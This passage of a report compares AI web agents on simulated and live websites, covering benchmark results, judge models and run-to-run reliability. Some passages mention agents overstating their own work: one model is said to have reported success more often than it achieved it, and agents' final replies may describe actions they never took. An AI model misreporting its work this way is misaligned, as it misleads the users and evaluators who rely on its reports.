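| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 91% | 18% | 24% |
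| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | – | 54% |

DeepSeek-R1 can't read images, so it worked from the page's text and did not detect the banner. Anupam and colleagues say it misled users, because it reported success more often than any other model. They may be wrong. A banner can cover a headline on the screen while leaving the text readable in the page's code, so an agent that reads only text could list the headlines correctly without closing the banner. Nobody checked whether DeepSeek-R1's answers were right. In the main comparison, participants rated it the highest of the five models, which is hard to explain if most of its answers were false.

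If a banner covers the Book button on a booking form, the agent can't get by with reading the text behind it, because its clicks have to reach the page. The low rates of closing banners come from 2025 models, however, and are surprising for such a common obstacle. The harness that all five models shared may account for some of the difficulty.

Anupam and colleagues tested whether models could stand in for human voters. On 25 tasks, GPT-4o agreed with the original participant 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%. The majority vote of a new group of people matched the original participant 63% of the time, which falls between the two models, although the researchers see a large gap between models and people. Most of the human disagreement was about when to call a tie. With ties removed, the majority agreed with the original choice every time, but there is no equivalent figure for the models. The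 votes record only which of two agents did better, and a person can prefer one even when both failed the task.

Badly built pages also hinder agents. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) describes an AudioEye study of 1,560 task attempts on six websites. On the site with the most accessibility problems, agents completed 31% of tasks before the problems were fixed and 96% afterwards. AudioEye sells accessibility services, and this site had the most room for improvement. But the direction of the effect makes sense, because an agent that reads the accessibility tree depends on the same labels as a screen reader.

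### Eight blind users over three weeks

Most of these trials used tasks written for a test. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) instead followed eight blind people who used an agent on their own computers for three weeks. The participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, including Word, Excel, Outlook and Zoom. The study shows how an agent fails people who can't easily check what it has done, but not how often agents succeed on live sites, because none of the tasks was on the web.

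The agent, which used GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands, a low success rate given that many were short, such as changing a font or inserting a table. It partly completed another 34.3%, getting through about two-thirds of the necessary steps on average. In the remaining 13.2%, it made no valid progress, got stuck or produced the wrong result. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model in the first version of *ClawBench*, completed 48.5% when the researchers replayed the commands with it. The difference from GPT-5 could be due to chance.

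GPT-5 failed in 597 attempts. In 147 of them, it took actions that didn't fit what was on the screen, such as looking for a control under the wrong tab. In 128, it didn't find an option behind a menu or dialog box. In 102, it followed a familiar procedure that was wrong for the program. In 68, it chose a common default, such as normal margins when the user had asked for custom ones. WebShop agents made a similar mistake when they bought a bottle in the default size.

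Other attempts went wrong near the end. Among the 431 partly completed commands, the agent missed one of the user's requirements in 89, for example by changing the font but not its size. In 76, it stopped too early or kept going when it should have stopped. In one run, it added the requested spreadsheet tab and then kept adding more. In another, where it had to save a Word file as a PDF, it opened the export menu and selected PDF but never pressed Save, much like filling in a booking form without submitting it.

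The 52.5% covers only the tasks that participants were willing to hand over. Some avoided anything involving banking, passwords or personal documents, and some stopped trying a type of task after repeated failures. Kodandaram and colleagues also encouraged everyone to give at least ten commands a day, so some commands may have been given only for the study. One participant wanted the agent to ask "before clicking something important". If people are as cautious with web agents in everyday use, success rates from that use will mostly reflect low-stakes tasks rather than bookings and payments.

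## The same agents on simulated and real sites, and over repeated runs

The models in ClawBench scored far lower on live sites than on WebArena, but the tasks and harnesses also differed. To find out whether a simulated test predicts performance on real websites, researchers have to run the same agents on both.

Results from simulated and real sites can agree on the agents' success rates, their ranking, or the mistakes they make, and agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. If a simulated shop overstated every agent's success rate by 20 points, a company could still use it to choose the best agent, but not to decide whether that agent should buy things unsupervised.

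Robotics researchers have the same problem, and some run paired trials in simulation and on real robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes several. In one, a simulator built on a video-generating model predicted fairly well which unfamiliar conditions would give a robot the most trouble (a correlation of 0.86 for the best control program), but it underestimated how often the robot succeeded. Another trial covered ten combinations, too few to tell a correlation of 0.90 from one of 0.51, and the paired trials of web agents are even smaller.

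### WebShop's agents on Amazon and eBay

In 2022, Yao and colleagues ran their agents on amazon.com and ebay.com, using 100 of WebShop's test instructions and no further training. The table gives the task score, which includes partial credit, followed by the success rate.

| Shopper | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 45.6 / 9.6% | 45.8 / 19% | 31.7 / 7% |
| Agent trained by imitation | 59.9 / 29.1% | 61.5 / 27% | 58.2 / 21% |
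| Same agent after practice in WebShop | 62.4 / 28.7% | 65.9 / 25% | 62.3 / 21% |
| People | 82.1 / 59.6% | 88.2 / 65% | 79.7 / 40% |

The trained agents' results on Amazon were within four points of their WebShop results, and the ranking by task score was the same on all three sites. However, a program scored the WebShop purchases, and the researchers scored those on the real sites by hand. Hand scoring had raised the experts' average in WebShop by eight points, so it may have hidden a small drop on the real sites.

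The benefit of training also looked larger in WebShop than on Amazon. The agent trained by imitation succeeded 19.5 points more often than the fixed rule in WebShop but only eight points more often on Amazon, and with 100 instructions a gap of eight could be due to chance. The rule pastes the whole instruction into the search box, and Yao and colleagues think it did better on Amazon because Amazon's search engine is better than theirs. On eBay, long queries sometimes returned no results. People also did much worse on eBay, which doesn't allow some product categories, such as food, so the agents' lower success rates there are partly due to the site itself.

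The agents' mistakes also carried over from WebShop to the real sites. Practice in WebShop had made the agent better at matching attributes but worse at choosing options such as size and colour. On Amazon and eBay, the practised agent again did better on attributes and worse on options than the agent trained only by imitation. Its option score was 47 against 54 on Amazon, and 40 against 52 on eBay.

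The Amazon test covered very little of a real purchase. A script fetched each page, extracted details such as the title, price and options, and presented them in WebShop's plain format with a list of permitted actions, so the agents never saw Amazon's own pages. On the real site, the agents could only run searches and open products. The software held back every click on an option or on Buy, and the researchers scored those choices afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that the agents could match requests to products in a real catalogue, but not that they could operate Amazon. The 2018 copy of the Alaska Airlines form, by contrast, kept the real layout but had no live site behind it.

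### Three models on copies and on real sites

In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote 532 tedious tasks for WebArena's copied websites, such as adding up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. They also gave three of the models they tested 70 tasks on real websites. GPT-5 succeeded on 48.3% of tasks on the copies and 31.4% on the real sites, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 36.8% and 24.3%, and GPT-4o on 3.4% and 5.7%.

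The three models ranked in the same order on the simulated and real sites, though this would happen by chance one time in six. GPT-4o was clearly the weakest on the real sites too, but GPT-5 completed only five more tasks than Gemini there, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both of the stronger models lost about a third of their success rate on the real sites. A third of the real tasks could have been impossible for any agent, as Miyai and colleagues report that many real sites block agents, or the real tasks could have been harder. Most of the tasks involve collecting information, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well agents make bookings.

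### Two live tests, 30 points apart

A test can use real websites and still overstate what agents can do. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live sites. By early 2025, the developers of OpenAI's Operator and the open-source agent Browser-Use had reported success rates close to 90% on it. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, doubted these figures and built a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. At least two people checked each run, and the researchers also had judge models score the same runs using WebJudge, a method they developed.

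| Success rate on Online-Mind2Web | Scored by people | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 59.7% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 39.8% |
| Browser-Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 40.1% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 35.8% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 34.7% |

Operator and Browser-Use scored about the same on WebVoyager, but Operator succeeded twice as often as Browser-Use on the new test. WebVoyager had also overstated both agents' success rates.

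One reason is that many WebVoyager tasks are easy. A language model wrote many of them, using older tasks as a starting point. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web and 3% of the hardest tasks in that second sample.

WebVoyager's judge model was also too lenient. It reads the agent's final reply, which may describe things the agent never did. With GPT-4o as the judge, its verdicts matched human verdicts on 74% of runs, compared with 84% for WebJudge, which doesn't use the final reply.

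Part of the drop comes from a change in the rules. Xue and colleagues gave each agent a starting page and told it not to use Google, because they wanted to measure how well it could navigate a website. Someone who only wants an answer wouldn't mind if the agent found it through Google, but to make a booking, the agent would still have to fill in the form.

*Back to Basics* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison because the same researchers ran one agent on both tests. The agent succeeded on 60.3% of WebVoyager's tasks and 25.7% of Online-Mind2Web's. The researchers then removed outdated tasks and tasks that no agent could complete from their network, for example because the site blocked it. The success rates rose to 69.2% and 26.1%, so blocked sites don't explain the gap. The judge had passed the agent on 17 of the 107 removed WebVoyager tasks, and some of those passes were presumably mistakes.

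Agents succeed much less often on tasks with more steps. On Online-Mind2Web tasks that take a person at most five steps, Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 90.4% of the time and Operator 83.1%. Averaged over the six agents, success fell by 31.6 points on tasks of six to ten steps and by another 15.4 points on longer ones. An average score therefore depends heavily on how many short tasks the test includes.

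Wrong or missing filters and sorting accounted for 57.7% of Operator's errors. Operator often ignored or misapplied a limit on price or dates. Like many WebShop agents, it found roughly what the user wanted but missed one requirement. Strict marking could account for some of Operator's errors, since under WebJudge's instructions a run fails if it filters for items under $25 when the user asked for under $50.

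### Scores above 90% in 2026

Newer models score far higher on Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reports a success rate of 92.8% for GPT-5.4 using only screenshots, and 70.9% for the agent in the ChatGPT Atlas browser. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* includes a customer's report that the model scored 84%, "a meaningful jump" over GPT-5.5. eCommerceNews identifies the customer as Browserbase, which supplies browsers for agents.

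These reports are hard to reconcile. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.4, yet Browserbase apparently measured it at well below 84%. Unless GPT-5.5 was much worse than its predecessor, the two companies must have tested or scored the models differently. In *Online Mind2Web*, a list of published results, Steel.dev ranks Browser-Use's commercial agent first with 97.0%, but warns that this figure and OpenAI's come from different judges and that the raw data behind OpenAI's score are not public. For two agents that scored about 90%, all 300 runs are public, so outsiders can check those results.

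The choice of judge can easily shift a score by ten points, as it did for the same Operator runs in the table above. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) also rescored fixed sets of runs in *Same Executions, Different Gaps*. When the judge had to find recorded evidence that a task was complete, instead of predicting whether it was, most of one agent's lead over another could disappear, although the ranking stayed the same.

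The harness also affects results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) warns that results depend on the agent's environment and instructions, and Browserbase ran some of the tests of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in its own harness. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* reports that the model scored about 70% on Online-Mind2Web. Beebom's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5 Computer Use That Clicks, Types, and Scrolls* reports that it scored 88.9% on WebVoyager, less than two points ahead of OpenAI's agent.

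Even so, differences in judging can't explain most of the rise from 61% to above 90% in about a year, so agents have become much better at this kind of task. OpenAI has since worked on speed too, and reports in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the model and an updated harness together complete Mind2Web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

GPT-5.4's other scores show that it matters little whether a site is live or simulated. It succeeded on 92.8% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web's live sites, but on 67.3% of tasks in WebArena Verified, which uses copies of sites. On ClawBench's live sites, it succeeded on 6.5%, though in at least half of those runs it never opened a page. The harness, scoring and tasks differed each time. ClawBench consists of write tasks, while much of Online-Mind2Web involves finding and filtering things.

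### Replicas of Airbnb, Uber and United

For *REAL* (2025), Garg, Caples and colleagues built working replicas of 11 well-known sites, including Airbnb, Amazon, Uber and United Airlines. The prices, dates and stock never change, so every agent faces the same site. The 112 tasks include bookings and purchases, which a program checks by comparing the site's stored data before and after the run. Every required change must match exactly.

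In the researchers' standard harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate at 41.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 38.4% and o3 at 34.8%. People given three minutes per task and no preparation succeeded 96.4% of the time. The replica of United's site, where the agent searches for flights, picks seats and books tickets, was one of the two hardest for the models. These models date from early 2025, and current ones would very probably do much better.

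The replicas leave out some of the obstacles on real sites. The agent is already logged in, and there are no CAPTCHAs. Slow responses and errors, such as a failure to find a driver on the copy of Uber, occur only when researchers switch them on.

There appears to be no published comparison of agents on these replicas and on the original sites. The closest substitute is to compare the results of models tested on both REAL and Online-Mind2Web, but the outcome depends on the harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL, 2025), from Princeton, tested 12 models on Online-Mind2Web, each in one or both of two harnesses.

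| Success rate | REAL | Online-Mind2Web, Browser-Use | Online-Mind2Web, SeeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.1% | 39.3% | 30.3% |
| o3 | 34.8% | 29.0% | 39.0% |

Claude beat o3 on REAL's replica sites. On the live sites, Claude also won in the Browser-Use harness, but o3 won by nearly nine points in SeeAct. A company choosing a model by its REAL score would therefore need to test it again in the harness it planned to use.

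The companies' own agents differed even more. On REAL, Anthropic's computer-use agent succeeded 42.9% of the time and OpenAI's 7.1%. On the live sites of Online-Mind2Web, Operator, which is based on OpenAI's agent, completed 61% of tasks, slightly more than Anthropic's agent. An agent that does this well on live sites can hardly be so bad at using replicas, so the 7.1% is more likely due to a poor fit with REAL's software.

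Garg and colleagues describe mistakes that also occur on real sites. One agent had to buy two items but clicked the wrong button for the second. It checked out with one item in the cart and concluded that it had finished. Others opened a menu for scheduling a later ride and couldn't navigate back.

### Running the same task again

HAL's researchers have stopped adding new models to their leaderboard and now concentrate on measuring reliability, according to a notice on its *Online Mind2Web* page. This is needed because each of the 22 results there comes from a single run. GPT-5 leads with 42.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 is second with 40.0%, a difference of seven tasks out of 300, which a second run could easily reverse.

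Rabanser and colleagues, who include members of the HAL team, distinguish several kinds of consistency. An agent can get the same result on a task each time, take similar steps, or use similar amounts of time and money. Someone who lets an agent make a monthly booking cares most about the result. But if the agent's steps vary, a successful trial run is less reassuring, because the next run might go through a page where a box for travel insurance is already ticked.

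In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied why an agent that has completed a task once may fail when it tries again. They repeated desktop tasks from OSWorld and found that reliability depended on how clearly the task was specified and how much the agent's behaviour varied between runs. For example, an agent asked to book a flight to "San José" might choose Costa Rica on one run and California on the next. They recommend letting agents ask about unclear instructions and favouring strategies that work every time over those that work only sometimes.

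The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time can be large even in a simulated shop. The agent in *TSBPO* solved 87% of its 500 WebShop requests at least once in six tries. It solved between 49% and 80% of all requests on all six tries, depending on how its failures were spread across the requests it could solve. If it was equally likely to fail on each of those, the share would be about 56%. Success rates also fell sharply in Visa's shopping scenarios and in ST-WebAgentBench when every attempt had to succeed.

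The best result on repeated attempts at real websites comes from an OpenAI customer quoted on the GPT-5.4 page, who reports testing the model on about 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations. It succeeded on 95% at the first attempt and on 100% within three attempts, compared with 73% to 79% for earlier OpenAI models. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of failing, the agent would fail three times in a row on about four of the 30,000 sites, which rounds to 100% success. On the same assumption, it would succeed three times in a row on only 86% of sites.

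A company selected this testimonial, and it's unclear whether the agent only looked up bills or also paid them. If it paid them, a second attempt could pay a bill twice.

Repeating a test on live sites is hard because the attempts can affect each other. *Back to Basics* found that bot checks became more common as more requests came from one address, so earlier attempts could cause a later one to fail. Its Online-Mind2Web tests therefore left two minutes between runs on the same site. Sites also change between runs, and *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) says it is unclear whether published WebVoyager results are stable. The judge contributes less to the variation. When Xue and colleagues had WebJudge score the same runs three times, the standard deviation of the success rates was only about one point.

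### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Supporters of simulated tests argue that these tests rank agents usefully and show why agents fail. Bai and colleagues point out that a site that behaves the same way every time removes random influences, so researchers can attribute a failure to the agent. Miyai and colleagues add that some tasks are almost impossible to score on a live site because the number of reviews or products changes from day to day. Yuan and colleagues try to make their generated sites more realistic by using pictures and text from sites such as Amazon and Booking.com. These are good reasons to expect scores on simulated sites to carry over to real ones, but they don't measure whether that happens.

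Critics argue that simulated tests mostly reward skills that matter less on real sites and leave out skills that matter more. For instance, an agent that pasted the whole request into WebShop's weak search engine got poor results, while Amazon's search engine handled such queries much better. An agent gets no credit on REAL for dealing with a login page, yet login pages and anti-bot walls caused many of the failures in ClawBench.

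The paired results support the first view when the differences between agents are large. Agents that were far apart on a simulated site usually kept their order on real ones. The fixed rule and the trained agents did so by task score on Amazon and eBay, as did GPT-4o and GPT-5 in WebChoreArena. When two agents were within about ten points of each other, their order could change with the harness or by chance.

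The paired results don't provide a way to convert a simulated success rate into a real one, because the gap between the two varied. The trained WebShop agents did about as well on Amazon, while the stronger models in WebChoreArena lost a third of their success on real sites.

None of these pairs covers the most important step in a booking, either. The WebShop agents couldn't press Buy on Amazon, and the WebChoreArena tasks were mainly about collecting information. For a better test, researchers could have one agent book the same flights on REAL's copy of United's site and on the airline's own site, using the same harness and stopping both runs just before payment. Comparing the completed forms field by field over several attempts would show whether the agent enters the same wrong dates and airports on both sites.
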